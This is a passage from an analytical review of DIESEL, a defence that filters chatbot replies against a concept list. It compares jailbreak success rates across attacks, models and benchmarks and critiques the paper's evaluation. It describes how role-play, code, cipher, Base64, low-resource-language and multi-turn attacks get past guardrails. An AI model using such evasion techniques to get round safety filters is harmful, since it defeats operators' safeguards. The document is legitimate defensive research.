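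Code attacks hide the request in a program. *DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark called CodeAttack, which splits the request into pieces, such as the items of a Python list. A model that completes the program may put its harmful answer in comments or text values. The words remain readable, so an embedding should still capture some of the subject, but the surrounding syntax adds a lot of unrelated material.

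### Conversations over several turns

In a multi-turn attack, the user approaches the harmful goal gradually. Dang and colleagues cite Foot-In-The-Door, which escalates the request from turn to turn. Each reply is plain text, but early replies may be harmless on their own, and a later one may say only how to change "the second step" of something the model explained earlier.

DIESEL computes its safety score from the current reply alone. It could still catch a final reply that names the forbidden subject, but it can't detect that five acceptable answers combine into an unacceptable one. A filter could embed the whole conversation instead, but then the earlier harmless text would dilute the latest reply, as the story does in nested fiction.

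### Uncensored models

Ganon and colleagues also tested DIESEL without any jailbreak, on uncensored versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna. Developers make such models by fine-tuning on data without refusals, so the models answer harmful requests directly. This setup removes the effect of refusal training but does not attack the filter, because nobody has written the prompt to produce an unusual reply.

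Testing DIESEL on an uncensored model isolates the filter's own contribution. When an ordinary chat model is jailbroken, its refusal training may still help DIESEL, because the five candidate tokens may include one that leads back to a refusal. An uncensored model's candidates are much less likely to include such a token. But the test doesn't show what happens when an attack pushes the probability of one harmful token close to 1 or makes the model answer in fiction.

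The same paper's results for in-context defence (ICD) show that one kind of test cannot replace the other. ICD adds an example of a refused request to the prompt. On uncensored Mistral, it lowered the ASR from 100% to between 6% and 28%, depending on the category of harm. But on the standard Mistral chat model under the Andriushchenko attack, the ASR was 88% without a defence and 92% with ICD.

Ganon and colleagues report a starting value of 100% for all five of the categories they list, on all three uncensored models, which suggests that they kept only the requests that the undefended model had answered unsafely. The attacker in this test isn't very realistic, because anyone who downloads an uncensored model can run it without DIESEL. The results therefore matter mainly to an operator who offers such a model to others and controls the filter.

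### Where the requests come from

Ganon and colleagues tested jailbreaks by wrapping them around harmful requests from AdvBench, a set of 520 short instructions, such as to write a virus that disables antivirus software or a fake news article about a candidate. Many name the harm outright. DIESEL's concept list includes "Virus" and "Fake News", so a reply that begins by restating one of these requests should be among the easier ones for it to recognise.

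HarmBench is broader. Its standard set, which Atil and colleagues used alongside AdvBench, has 200 requests: 58 on illegal activities, 40 on cybercrime, 34 on misinformation, 28 on chemical and biological weapons, 21 on other harmful content and 19 on harassment. One is for instructions to make a chemical warfare agent, identified only by name. A filter would flag the reply only if its encoder placed that name near a phrase about chemical weapons.

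The choice of request set can change the results a lot when no attack is used. Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 0.6% of AdvBench's plain English requests and 11.5% of HarmBench's. Under the Andriushchenko attack, the results were almost the same for both sets. AdvBench is useful for showing that a jailbreak works, because models nearly always refuse its requests otherwise, but it offers less variety for testing a filter.

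For the uncensored models, Ganon and colleagues drew about 400 requests from BeaverTails, a collection of roughly 17,000 unsafe prompts, and kept the proportions of its 14 categories. They also took prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish from the Aya Red-Teaming set. They mention no jailbreak in that experiment, so they tested other languages and jailbreaks separately. Combining the two can matter, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4 in Turkish.

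### Who decides that a reply is unsafe

Researchers can't read thousands of replies by hand, so they use another language model to judge them. Ganon and colleagues use Llama Guard 3, whose hazard categories follow the MLCommons taxonomy. Twelve of the entries on DIESEL's concept list follow the same taxonomy, so the filter and the judge share part of their definition of harm. This probably tilts the test somewhat in DIESEL's favour. Both may also miss harms that the taxonomy doesn't cover.

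Atil and colleagues used GPT-4o to label each reply safe, unsafe or invalid, and counted only the unsafe ones in the attack success rate (ASR). They didn't translate replies into English first, because GPT-4o had labelled them more accurately without translation in early trials. To check the labels, native speakers of every language except Swahili, nine of the ten, each annotated 100 replies. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance level), ranged from 0.70 for Bengali to 0.86 for English, so the ASR for Bengali is less certain than the one for English.

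Yin and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge whether an attack had produced harmful help, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge whether the system had refused a harmless request. A safe redirection didn't count as a successful attack, and a cautious but useful answer didn't count as a refusal. This matters for a method such as DIESEL, which often changes the subject of a reply instead of refusing.

### How existing guardrails cope with wrapped requests

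Guardrails that detect a harmful request may miss it inside a jailbreak. In *DecipherGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,879 harmful requests from four sets, including AdvBench, and applied ten single-turn attacks to each, which gave 18,790 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 3 flagged 81.64% of the original requests and 57.48% of the jailbreak prompts. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 76.64% and 39.19%, respectively.

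The paper describes these losses as 24% and 37%, but they are percentage points. In relative terms, Llama Guard 3 lost about 30% of its detections and OpenAI's service about 49%.

Most of the drop in Llama Guard's detection rate came from three of the ten attacks. It flagged only 2.55% of the requests in Base64, 4.84% of those in a Caesar cipher and 32.73% of those in Zulu. Each attack contributes the same number of prompts, so Llama Guard must have flagged about 76% on average across the other seven, only about 5 points below its rate on the unwrapped requests. The role-play, fiction and code templates together lowered its detection rate much less than the encodings and Zulu did.

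These results are for prompts, not replies, and Yang and colleagues didn't run the prompts on a chatbot to see which ones worked. A missed detection does no harm if the model can't decode a Base64 request or refuses it. If the model answers in plain English, a filter on the reply could still catch the harmful content. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate how much worse a response filter would perform. They do suggest testing encoded replies, which would probably confuse a filter in the same way as encoded prompts.

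Yang and colleagues' system decodes or translates the text before classifying it. This step alone raised Llama Guard's detection rate on wrapped requests from 57.65% to 76.23% (the paper's starting figure differs slightly between comparisons). An operator could also decode finished replies before embedding them. This would be harder with DIESEL, because the software would have to recognise and decode a half-written reply at every token.

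### What newer tests include

Tests from 2025 and 2026 cover more kinds of reply than Ganon and colleagues' four attacks. Yin and colleagues, whose defence screens prompts, also included PAIR, where a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt, and what they call adaptive random search, apparently of the Andriushchenko type. Dang and colleagues added requests in several languages and ReNeLLM, an attack that rewrites a request and embeds it in nested scenarios. The table compares the attacks used in the five papers' main tests.

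| Scenario | Ganon and colleagues | Atil and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Dang and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense suffix | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Optimised readable text | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Rules plus suffix | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| Fiction or persona | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Formal logic | no | yes | no | no | no |
| Other languages | without a jailbreak | yes | Zulu | yes | no |
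| Cipher or encoding | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Program code | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Several turns | no | no | no | no | no |

Adding more attacks doesn't necessarily make a test harder, because some may no longer work. Yin and colleagues took many of their prompts from public collections, and some of these had stopped working. A set of 100 handwritten jailbreaks had an attack success rate of 0% on Qwen2.5-72B without a defence, so it can't be used to measure what a filter adds. On the same undefended model, plain harmful requests had a success rate of 5%, GCG prompts 7%, and adaptive random search 83%.

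DIESEL's tests leave out logic, code, ciphers and multi-turn conversations. Logic prompts are perhaps the least worrying omission, if the replies to them turn out to be ordinary prose. Multi-turn attacks are a more serious omission because DIESEL keeps no record of earlier replies. Ganon and colleagues name them as future work, as do Dang and colleagues for their own defence.

Testing DIESEL on encoded replies would require a different judge as well as new prompts. The DIESEL tests use Llama Guard 3 as the judge, and it flagged fewer than 3% of Yang and colleagues' Base64 prompts. If it is equally poor at flagging harmful Base64 replies, it would label most of them safe, and DIESEL's ASR would look very low even if DIESEL had stopped none of them.

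## What the jailbreak tests of DIESEL found

DIESEL greatly reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of every jailbreak that worked well on the undefended models. Averaged over three models and four attacks, 63% of harmful requests ended in an unsafe reply without a defence, compared with 19% with DIESEL and 43% with the best of the four rival defences. DIESEL's developers produced all of these figures, and their test design makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from comparing replies with a concept list.

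### Four attacks on three chat models

Ganon and colleagues ran the standard chat versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B on AdvBench requests under each attack, with Llama Guard 3 as the judge. They repeated the tests with four other defences in place of DIESEL. RAIN searches through possible continuations and has the model assess them. The other three work on the prompt. The perplexity filter rejects improbable text, in-context defence (ICD) adds an example of a refused request, and Self-Reminder adds instructions to answer responsibly. The last column gives the lowest ASR among these four defences.

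| Model | Attack | No defence | DIESEL | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | "Adaptive" | 93% | 22% | 84% (ICD) |
| Llama 3 | AutoDAN | 61% | 19% | 11% (perplexity) |
| Llama 3 | DeepInception | 5% | 2% | 0% (ICD) |
| Llama 3 | GCG | 7% | 5% | 0% (perplexity) |
| Mistral | "Adaptive" | 88% | 24% | 78% (RAIN) |
| Mistral | AutoDAN | 93% | 15% | 50% (perplexity) |
| Mistral | DeepInception | 44% | 12% | 5% (ICD) |
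| Mistral | GCG | 65% | 20% | 0% (perplexity) |
| Vicuna | "Adaptive" | 91% | 35% | 88% (RAIN) |
| Vicuna | AutoDAN | 69% | 19% | 29% (Self-Reminder) |
| Vicuna | DeepInception | 54% | 19% | 33% (RAIN) |
| Vicuna | GCG | 90% | 40% | 0% (perplexity) |

DIESEL's advantage is clearest under the "Adaptive" attack, which combines rules with an optimised suffix. DIESEL reduced the attack's success rate to between 22% and 35%, while no rival method brought it below 78% on any model.

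In the ten rows where the undefended ASR was at least 44%, DIESEL cut it by 56% to 84%. That range is fairly narrow for attacks that build their prompts so differently, which fits the argument that a filter on the reply is less affected by the prompt's wording. Results for the perplexity filter, which checks only the prompt, varied far more. It stopped GCG completely but had no effect on the "Adaptive" attack.

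Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average log probability of the tokens).

If every token has a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Ganon and colleagues computed perplexity with GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, and set the threshold at the highest score in the dataset, presumably among the requests without an attack. GCG's nonsense suffix raises a prompt's perplexity far above that threshold. An operator could run the perplexity filter on the prompt and DIESEL on the reply, which should stop GCG and leave DIESEL to handle more readable attacks. Ganon and colleagues did not test this combination.

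The results for DeepInception are more surprising, because a story around harmful instructions should make the reply less similar to the concept list. DIESEL still reduced the ASR from 44% to 12% on Mistral and from 54% to 19% on Vicuna. It may have detected the instructions early in the story, or it may have responded to the story's dark subject matter. Ganon and colleagues print no replies from this attack, so their paper doesn't show which explanation is right.

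The choice of judge may also matter a lot for stories. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) reports an ASR of 100% for DeepInception on undefended Vicuna 7B, nearly twice Ganon and colleagues' figure. The two papers' figures for GCG are much closer, at 98% and 90%. The DeepInception replies averaged a lower harmfulness score than the GCG replies, 3.84 against 4.88. Many of the DeepInception replies may be stories with vague instructions, which one judge would label unsafe and another safe.

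### The claim to rank first or second

In Ganon and colleagues' results, DIESEL ranked first in six of the twelve cases and second in four, but they write that it ranks first or second in all of them. On Llama 3 it came third under DeepInception, behind ICD at 0% and Self-Reminder at 1%. Under GCG it came fourth, behind the perplexity filter at 0% and ICD and RAIN at 4% each. In the March 2025 version of the table, they underlined the DeepInception result as second best, although two other defenses had lower scores.

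The mistake matters little in practice. Llama 3 already refused nearly all of these prompts, so no defence had much room to improve on it, and the ranking of scores as close as 4%, 5% and 6% could easily change in another run.

### How precise the figures are

Ganon and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used for each combination of model and attack. With 100 prompts, an ASR of 20% would have a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. With all 520 AdvBench requests, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

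The perplexity filter's results give a rough idea of the noise in the ASR figures. The filter either rejects a prompt or passes it on unchanged, so it can't make an attack more successful. But on Vicuna under AutoDAN, the ASR was 77% with the filter and 69% without a defence. The extra 8 points presumably come from sampling, since the model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Sampling could easily produce a gap that large with 100 prompts, but it would be surprising with 520.

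DIESEL's own results vary by more than this. Ganon and colleagues tested Mistral under GCG with the full list again in a separate experiment on concept lists. DIESEL's ASR was 2.2% there, compared with 20% in the other experiment, and the undefended ASR was 70%, compared with 65%. They don't explain the difference. A fall from 93% to 22% is much too large to be noise of this kind, but DIESEL's lead over ICD on Vicuna under GCG, 40% against 44%, is almost no evidence of which is better.

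The table also treats each attack separately, whereas an attacker can try several. GCG alone gets unsafe replies to 40% of requests on Vicuna with DIESEL running, so someone who tried all four attacks would succeed on at least 40%, assuming the same requests throughout. If the attacks succeeded independently of one another, the share would be

1 − 0.65 × 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.60 ≈ 0.74.

The true figure is probably between 40% and 74%, because a request that is easy for one attack is likely easy for the others. The same calculation gives upper estimates of 55% for Mistral and 41% for Llama 3.

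### Uncensored models without a jailbreak

Ganon and colleagues also tested DIESEL on uncensored models, using requests from BeaverTails. The table shows the ASR for DIESEL and two competing methods in the five most common categories of harm. Without a defence, the ASR was 100% in every category.

| Model | Defence | Violent crimes | Non-violent crimes | Sex-related crimes | Indiscriminate weapons | Hate |
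|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | DIESEL | 41.0% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3 | ICD | 35.9% | 60.5% | 53.3% | 38.1% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 | Perplexity | 73.1% | 74.4% | 76.7% | 85.7% | 43.1% |
| Mistral | DIESEL | 37.5% | 50.5% | 20.8% | 19.0% | 30.8% |
| Mistral | ICD | 6.2% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 23.8% | 28.2% |
| Mistral | Perplexity | 73.8% | 84.9% | 83.3% | 81.0% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna | DIESEL | 48.2% | 59.6% | 60.7% | 38.9% | 25.7% |
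| Vicuna | ICD | 63.9% | 55.6% | 42.9% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| Vicuna | Perplexity | 83.1% | 86.9% | 89.3% | 77.8% | 94.3% |

Even without a jailbreak, many replies generated with DIESEL were unsafe. On Llama 3, the ASR ranged from 23.8% for weapons to 52.3% for non-violent crimes, a broad category that includes fraud, theft, drugs and hacking. ICD had a lower ASR than DIESEL in four of the five categories on Mistral, and in nine of the fifteen cases overall. ICD uses only a single example in the prompt and no encoder.

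ICD did much worse under jailbreaks, with an ASR of at least 84% on all three models against the "Adaptive" attack. A model may follow the example refusal when the request is plain, but a strong jailbreak prompt can override the example the same way it overrides refusal training.

The starting value of 100% makes every defence look better than it is. It probably comes from keeping only requests that the undefended model had answered unsafely. Suppose the model answers a certain request unsafely 80% of the time, and researchers keep the request because the first reply was unsafe. If they ask again with no defence, there is a 20% chance of a safe reply, which would look like protection in the results.

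The perplexity filter again provides a rough check on DIESEL's effect. BeaverTails requests are ordinary sentences, so the filter should reject few of them, yet with it the ASR on Llama 3 was only 43.1% for hate, not much higher than DIESEL's 36.2%. Averaged over the five categories, DIESEL's ASR on Llama 3 was 59 points below the starting value of 100%, but only 30 points below the perplexity filter's average. The corresponding differences are 68 and 46 points for Mistral, and 53 and 40 for Vicuna. If the perplexity filter did reject some of these requests, the differences from its average understate DIESEL's effect. Running the undefended models a second time on the same requests would have shown how much of the drop occurs without any defense.

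Some groups were also very small. The printed percentages fit groups of 18 to 99 requests. For weapons on Mistral, DIESEL's 19.0% and ICD's 23.8% would be 4 and 5 unsafe replies out of 21.

### Six languages

Ganon and colleagues ran DIESEL on the Aya prompts, which are in six languages including Hindi, once with the concept list in the prompt's language and once with the English list. The ASR fell in all six languages. The list in the prompt's language often worked better, but the English list was sometimes as good or better, which they attribute to the large amount of English in the encoder's training data. They present the results in a chart without printed values.

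The English list's success is encouraging for an operator without a translator, but a matching test on harmless replies is still needed. An encoder trained mainly on English might give all Hindi sentences similar vectors, whatever their meaning. With a Hindi concept list, every Hindi reply would then score as close to a forbidden phrase, and DIESEL would stop many of them. This would lower the ASR but also make the chatbot less useful. Ganon and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary answers with standard English benchmarks, so their results don't rule this out.

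### What counts as a safe reply

Llama Guard 3 labels a reply safe if it detects no hazard from its list, even if the reply makes no sense. The ASR therefore doesn't distinguish a polite refusal from a useful alternative or from gibberish.

The six replies printed in the published paper differ in outcome. Two are harmless substitutes (the unity website and the time machine), and two break off. Llama 3 answered a request about identity theft by offering "a secure and ethical version of your request", but the excerpt ends before describing that version. Ganon and colleagues label the sixth, the unchanged reply about building a botnet, a failure. The concept list covers that subject, so a missing entry did not cause the failure.

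None of the six examples is the fixed refusal that DIESEL returns when every candidate falls below the cutoff. The examples show what reranking can do, but the main results don't give separate rates for replies that DIESEL steered and replies that it replaced with the refusal. The difference matters to users because a clear refusal is very different from a confident answer to some other question.

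The first version of the paper, from November 2024, contains longer replies, many of them stranger. Ganon and colleagues asked an uncensored Llama 3 for a program to steal data from a secure network, and with DIESEL it produced a review of a Star Trek episode about a station whose refrigeration fails. Under the GCG attack, a plan to steal from a charity became a song in which the thief still poses as a volunteer. One reply called shoplifting "a blatant act of theta blocking". In a more successful case, a prisoner who wanted a weapon to use against a snoring cellmate received advice about earplugs, white noise and sleeping positions.

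That version used a different formula that gave much more weight to safety, so the published version may break text less often. The judge was also different. GPT-4o scored each reply from 1 to 5 for how far it complied with the harmful request, and was instructed to give nonsense or irrelevant answers a 1, the same score as a clear refusal. The Star Trek review would therefore get the best possible score.

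Ganon and colleagues also had 20 people compare replies with and without DIESEL. The participants found DIESEL's reply safer in 80% of cases, equally safe in 10% and slightly less safe in 10%. This supports the automated scores, but the participants rated only safety, so a garbled reply could easily be rated safer.

### Whether the concept list explains the improvement

Twelve entries in DIESEL's list repeat the category descriptions of its judge, Llama Guard 3, almost word for word. The list omits only Llama Guard 3's categories for intellectual property and elections. DIESEL and Llama Guard 3 may both miss some harms, such as plagiarism. The GPT-4o judge's instructions mention plagiarism explicitly, but neither Llama Guard 3's categories nor DIESEL's later list does.

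The overlap between DIESEL's concept list and the judge's instructions doesn't guarantee a low ASR. The overlap was greater in the paper's first version, where Ganon and colleagues took the whole concept list from the unsafe activities in the judge's instructions. Yet under GCG, DIESEL reduced the share of replies with the worst score only from 92% to 64% on Mistral and from 93% to 71% on Vicuna. The larger reductions in the published version must come partly from the new algorithm, the longer list or the change of judge. The overlap still makes the test easier than one with an independent definition of harm.

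An operator could instead run Llama Guard 3 on each finished reply and block everything it flags. A fair comparison of DIESEL with that filter would require a different judge. Llama Guard 3 is also used to classify replies as unsafe in this test, so the filter would automatically score 0%.

The comparison with a trained output classifier matters because the other methods in the main table are mostly not response filters. The perplexity filter, ICD and Self-Reminder all act on the prompt, and RAIN has the jailbroken model evaluate its own text. DIESEL's better results against the "Adaptive" attack are good evidence for checking the reply with a separate model, but much weaker evidence that similarity to a list is the best way to check it.

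The difference in how the models chose tokens is another possible explanation. The undefended models sampled their tokens, while DIESEL always takes the token with the highest combined score. Suppose a jailbreak gives an agreeable opening a probability of 0.4 and a refusal 0.6. A model that samples will agree in 40% of runs, while a model that always takes the most probable token will never agree. If the probabilities are reversed, the sampling model will agree in 60% of runs and the other model will agree in all of them.

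Removing randomness can therefore raise or lower the ASR even without a concept list. It probably explains little of the improvement under the "Adaptive" attack, where undefended ASRs around 90% suggest that the most probable opening was usually to agree. It could explain more for DeepInception on Mistral or Vicuna, where about half the replies were unsafe. Ganon and colleagues don't report running the undefended models with the most probable token chosen every time, which would be needed to measure this effect.

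Removing the randomness does help the defender in one way. An attacker who resends a prompt to a model that samples may get a more harmful reply the second time, but with DIESEL the reply should stay the same, so the attacker would have to change the prompt. Ganon and colleagues' static tests don't include an attacker who does this in response to DIESEL.

### Newer models and independent tests

The three chat models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Vicuna and Mistral were easy to jailbreak even then, so a defence could show a larger effect on them. Larger models can follow more complicated instructions about the form of an answer, so these results may not apply to them. No independent test of DIESEL seems to have appeared.

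Later papers on similar defences have compared their methods with others. Yin and colleagues tested nine existing defences on Qwen2.5-72B, including RAIN, ICD and Self-Reminder, but not DIESEL. Dang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 to compare several defences that act while the model is running. ROSE, a decoding method, reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 62% to 20%. DIESEL's overall reduction was similar, from 63% to 19%, but the attacks and models were different, so the results don't show which method is better. ROSE's result also depended heavily on the attack, with an ASR of 0% for a role-play template called AIM and 49% for ciphers.

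Comparing DIESEL with SafeDecoding would also be useful, since both change token choices during generation. Ganon and colleagues left SafeDecoding out of their tests, and describe RAIN as the only other method of this kind that needs no fine-tuning. SafeDecoding's developers had not supplied an expert model for Mistral. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) trained one with SafeDecoding's own scripts and ran it on Mistral 7B v0.3, the version Ganon and colleagues used to test DIESEL. The same procedure would allow a direct comparison, with a judge whose definitions of harm are not on DIESEL's list.

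## How the concept list and the settings change protection and cost

With a concept list of broad category titles, DIESEL reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of the "Adaptive" attack only from 93% to 74%. With the category descriptions cut into 95 short phrases, the ASR fell to 32%. An operator can therefore more than halve the ASR by rewording the list, without changing the settings. Stricter lists and settings also have drawbacks for ordinary users, which the published tests measure much less well.

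### Short phrases and long descriptions

For this experiment, Ganon and colleagues built concept lists from the 14 hazard categories of Llama Guard 3, their judge, in three forms: titles, titles with full descriptions, and descriptions cut into short phrases. The description of code interpreter abuse, for example, became "abuse code interpreters", "denial of service attacks", "container escapes" and "privilege escalation exploits". They did the same with five broader categories. The table shows the ASR for each list under the "Adaptive" attack.

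| Wording of the list | Five broad categories | 14 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Titles only | 74% | 74% |
| Titles with full descriptions | 66% | 55% |
| Descriptions split into phrases | 42% (36 phrases) | 32% (95 phrases) |

Splitting the descriptions lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 24 points with five categories and by 23 points with 14. Increasing the number of categories from five to 14 lowered the ASR by at most 11 points, and did not lower it when the list contained only titles.

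This is probably because only the closest entry affects the safety score, so a single close match is enough. A long description rarely matches a reply closely, because its embedding mixes many topics. The description of non-violent crimes names 13 examples, including fraud, arson and hacking, and a reply about hacking has little to do with the other twelve.

A rough calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose the description's vector is the average of 13 vectors of length 1, one for each crime, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.3. A reply about hacking has a similarity of 0.5 to "hacking" and 0.1 to each of the other crimes. Its similarity to the whole description is

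(0.5 + 12 × 0.1) / √(13 + 13 × 12 × 0.3) ≈ 0.22.

The safety score γ is 0.50 with the split list, below the default cutoff of 0.6. The full description raises it to 0.78, so the reply passes.

Long descriptions weaken reranking even more. Suppose two candidate tokens differ by 0.26 in how close they bring the reply to "hacking", and don't differ on the other crimes. If the full description is represented by the average of 13 separate vectors, the difference shrinks to about 0.03, and the largest probability gap that DIESEL can overturn falls from about 1 to about 0.02. A real encoder processes the description as one text, so the loss could be smaller.

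The best entries seem to be both short and concrete. The titles are short but did worst, probably because instructions for one particular crime don't much resemble the name of a class of crimes.

DIESEL's default list doesn't fully follow this advice, since it includes 12 of the long descriptions unsplit. This may partly explain why DIESEL failed to stop the botnet request. The default list mentions denial of service attacks only inside a longer description, whereas the split list has them as a separate entry. Ganon and colleagues don't report trying that request with the split list.

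They also don't report how the six lists affected harmless replies, so the split lists may simply be stricter. If a list raises every similarity, the same cutoff stops more replies of all kinds, and the ASR falls even if the list is no better at separating harmful text from harmless text. A fairer comparison of ASRs would first set each list's cutoff so that all six stopped the same share of harmless replies.

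### The lists compared on Mistral

A separate experiment compared the three parts of the default list on Mistral and did measure answer quality, using accuracy on the TruthfulQA benchmark.

| Concept list | AutoDAN | GCG | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 70% | 36% |
| OpenAI's moderation categories | 66% | 60% | 36% |
| MLCommons descriptions | 36% | 48% | 37% |
| 42 short phrases | 20% | 26% | 37% |
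| All combined | 8% | 2.2% | 37% |

The short phrases did far better than either set of official descriptions. This fits the argument about concrete wording, but the short list's overlap with the AdvBench requests also helped. A list of everyday words might do worse against requests that use technical names.

The bottom row differs from the main results, even though Ganon and colleagues state that DIESEL's final configuration uses the combined list. Besides the gap for GCG (2.2% against 20%), the ASR for AutoDAN is 8% here and 15% in the main table. The undefended rate for AutoDAN also differs, at 80% here and 93% in the main table.

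The two experiments probably used different samples of prompts. Nine of the ten ASRs in the list comparison are even whole numbers, as they would be with 50 prompts, while the main table has many odd numbers. With 50 prompts, 8% would be four unsafe replies, so the gap between 8% and 15% could easily be chance, unlike the gap between 2.2% and 20%.

A result of 2.2% isn't possible with 50 prompts. It might be a misplaced decimal point, because 22% would be 11 of the 50 prompts and would nearly match the main table. But this is a guess, and Ganon and colleagues repeat the 2.2% in their text, where they call the improvement an order of magnitude. Unless a rerun with their code explains the difference, the higher figures are safer to rely on.

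### A list about horror

An operator can write a list for a subject unrelated to safety. Ganon and colleagues put 19 words on the list, including "ghost", "blood" and "haunted", and asked Llama 3 for horror stories. GPT-4o-mini, used as the judge, rated 38% of the stories less horrific with DIESEL than without it.

That is weak evidence of control over the subject. If DIESEL had no effect and the judge allowed no ties, about half the stories would come out less horrific by chance. The result suggests an effect only if most of the other 62% were ties, and Ganon and colleagues don't report how many were. In an experiment in their first version, 82% of film summaries were less horrific under DIESEL. But they were compared with summaries from the dataset, not with ones the same model wrote without DIESEL, so the model's own style could account for much of the difference.

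### How many candidates to rerank

Ganon and colleagues varied DIESEL's three settings one at a time and measured the ASR under AutoDAN and the average score on three benchmarks. They report that varying k, the number of candidate tokens, from 1 to 20 had little effect on either measure, and they chose five to save time. The small effect of k fits poorly with their argument for always keeping several candidates.

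With k = 1, DIESEL has nothing to rerank, so the spread d is 0 and it always chooses the model's most probable token. It still applies the cutoff and removes randomness from the choice of token. If the tests did include k = 1, and the ASR there was close to the ASR at k = 5, those two features can provide nearly all of DIESEL's protection without reranking.

This would help operators because a filter with one candidate needs one embedding per token instead of five. It also doesn't need the model's token probabilities, so an operator could apply it to text streaming from a chatbot that someone else runs.

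Reranking could still have an effect at k = 5, because changing k also changes how the cutoff behaves. If the most probable token falls below τ but another candidate doesn't, DIESEL stops the reply at k = 1 and continues at k = 5. With fewer candidates, it steers less and stops more often, and the two effects could roughly cancel out in the ASR. But users would get more refusals and fewer altered answers at k = 1.

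### The weight on safety

The results for α, the weight on the safety scores, suggest that reranking does contribute to protection, since α affects only reranking. Ganon and colleagues tried values from 5 to 35 and found that the ASR fell as α rose to 15. Above 15, they report diminishing returns and a possible loss of answer quality.

The formula for the combined score suggests why α = 5 would be too low. To overturn a probability gap close to 1, the spread in safety scores must exceed √(1/α), which is 0.45 at α = 5, 0.26 at α = 15 and 0.17 at α = 35. One token will rarely change the similarity by 0.45, so reranking at α = 5 can do little against a strong jailbreak. A larger α makes reranking effective later in the reply, but also lets smaller, less meaningful differences in similarity override the model's wording.

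DIESEL's first version had no cutoff, so its results give some idea of what reranking can do alone. On an uncensored Llama 3, the number of replies with the worst harmfulness score fell from 313 to 215 out of about 500. Replies with the second-worst score rose from 25 to 71, so part of the improvement came from replies that became only slightly less harmful. Under GCG, the first version's reductions were much smaller than the published version's. The missing cutoff may account for much of the difference, although other parts of the method and the judge also changed.

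Running the published method with τ = 0 would answer the question more directly, because no reply could then fall below the cutoff. The tested range of τ is 0 to 0.9 in the March 2025 version and 0.3 to 0.8 in the published paper. Neither discusses the ASR at the lower end, where DIESEL relies almost entirely on reranking.

### What the cutoff costs

Raising τ makes DIESEL stricter. The default of 0.6 allows a similarity of up to 0.4 to the closest entry on the list, while 0.8 allows only 0.2. Ganon and colleagues found that higher values lowered the ASR, but that above 0.6 the filter rejected too many harmless replies.

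Mixedbread's sample similarities for the encoder show why. If the question about sourdough ingredients were the only forbidden concept, raising the cutoff to 0.7 would block both the recipe and the remark about the bakery's 100-year-old starter. Raising it to 0.8 would also block the statement that the bakery is in the middle of the city.

The March 2025 version is inconsistent about utility on harmless prompts. According to a caption, utility stays high in a variant with τ = 0.8, but the appendix reports a significant drop above 0.6. The published paper omits that variant and still reports the drop.

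The right cutoff also depends on the list. An added phrase never raises γ, so at a fixed cutoff, a longer list stops every text that the shorter one stopped and possibly more. Ganon and colleagues argue that, because DIESEL uses only the closest match, an operator can add any number of concepts without degrading performance, but this can't be true of false alarms in general. TruthfulQA scores on Mistral stayed steady, so the combined list did little damage on those questions. An operator who adds a new subject should still check the cutoff again.

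The way Ganon and colleagues chose DIESEL's settings probably makes some of the main results look slightly too good. They selected α, k and τ using AutoDAN and three benchmarks, then reported DIESEL's performance on the same attack and benchmarks. They don't say whether they used separate prompts for selection and testing. This problem affects the results under the "Adaptive" attack less.

### Ordinary answers

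DIESEL barely changed the scores on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; SQuAD, which tests whether a model can find facts in a given passage; and TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods.

| Model | MMLU | SQuAD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, no defence | 48% | 94% | 50% |
| Llama 3, DIESEL | 48% | 94% | 50% |
| Mistral, no defence | 48% | 94% | 36% |
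| Mistral, DIESEL | 46% | 94% | 36% |
| Vicuna, no defence | 24% | 58% | 24% |
| Vicuna, DIESEL | 24% | 56% | 22% |

Ganon and colleagues used only 50 prompts each for MMLU and SQuAD, so one answer changes a score by two points. Across the three models, the net loss on these two benchmarks was two answers out of 300. This result rules out widespread damage but not a false alarm rate of 1%, which would be ten times the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues allowed for Anthropic's classifiers. Vicuna's MMLU result is also uninformative, because guessing among four options would score about 25%.

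The first version of DIESEL reduced truthfulness more than the later version. Llama 3 scored 51% on truthfulness with the first version, compared with 60% without a defence. The new formula seems to have reduced this loss.

The loss is clearer on Just-Eval, a benchmark that rates longer answers on a five-point scale. With DIESEL, the average score fell by 7.2% on Llama 3, 4.8% on Mistral and 8.3% on Vicuna. The table gives the scores with and without it.

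| Quality | Llama 3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.64 → 4.29 | 3.22 → 2.85 | 4.01 → 3.42 |
| Clarity | 4.91 → 4.64 | 4.35 → 4.37 | 4.77 → 4.67 |
| Factuality | 4.56 → 4.35 | 3.89 → 3.95 | 4.37 → 4.38 |
| Depth | 3.90 → 3.58 | 2.36 → 2.11 | 3.23 → 2.68 |
| Engagement | 4.12 → 3.69 | 2.89 → 2.61 | 3.43 → 3.01 |

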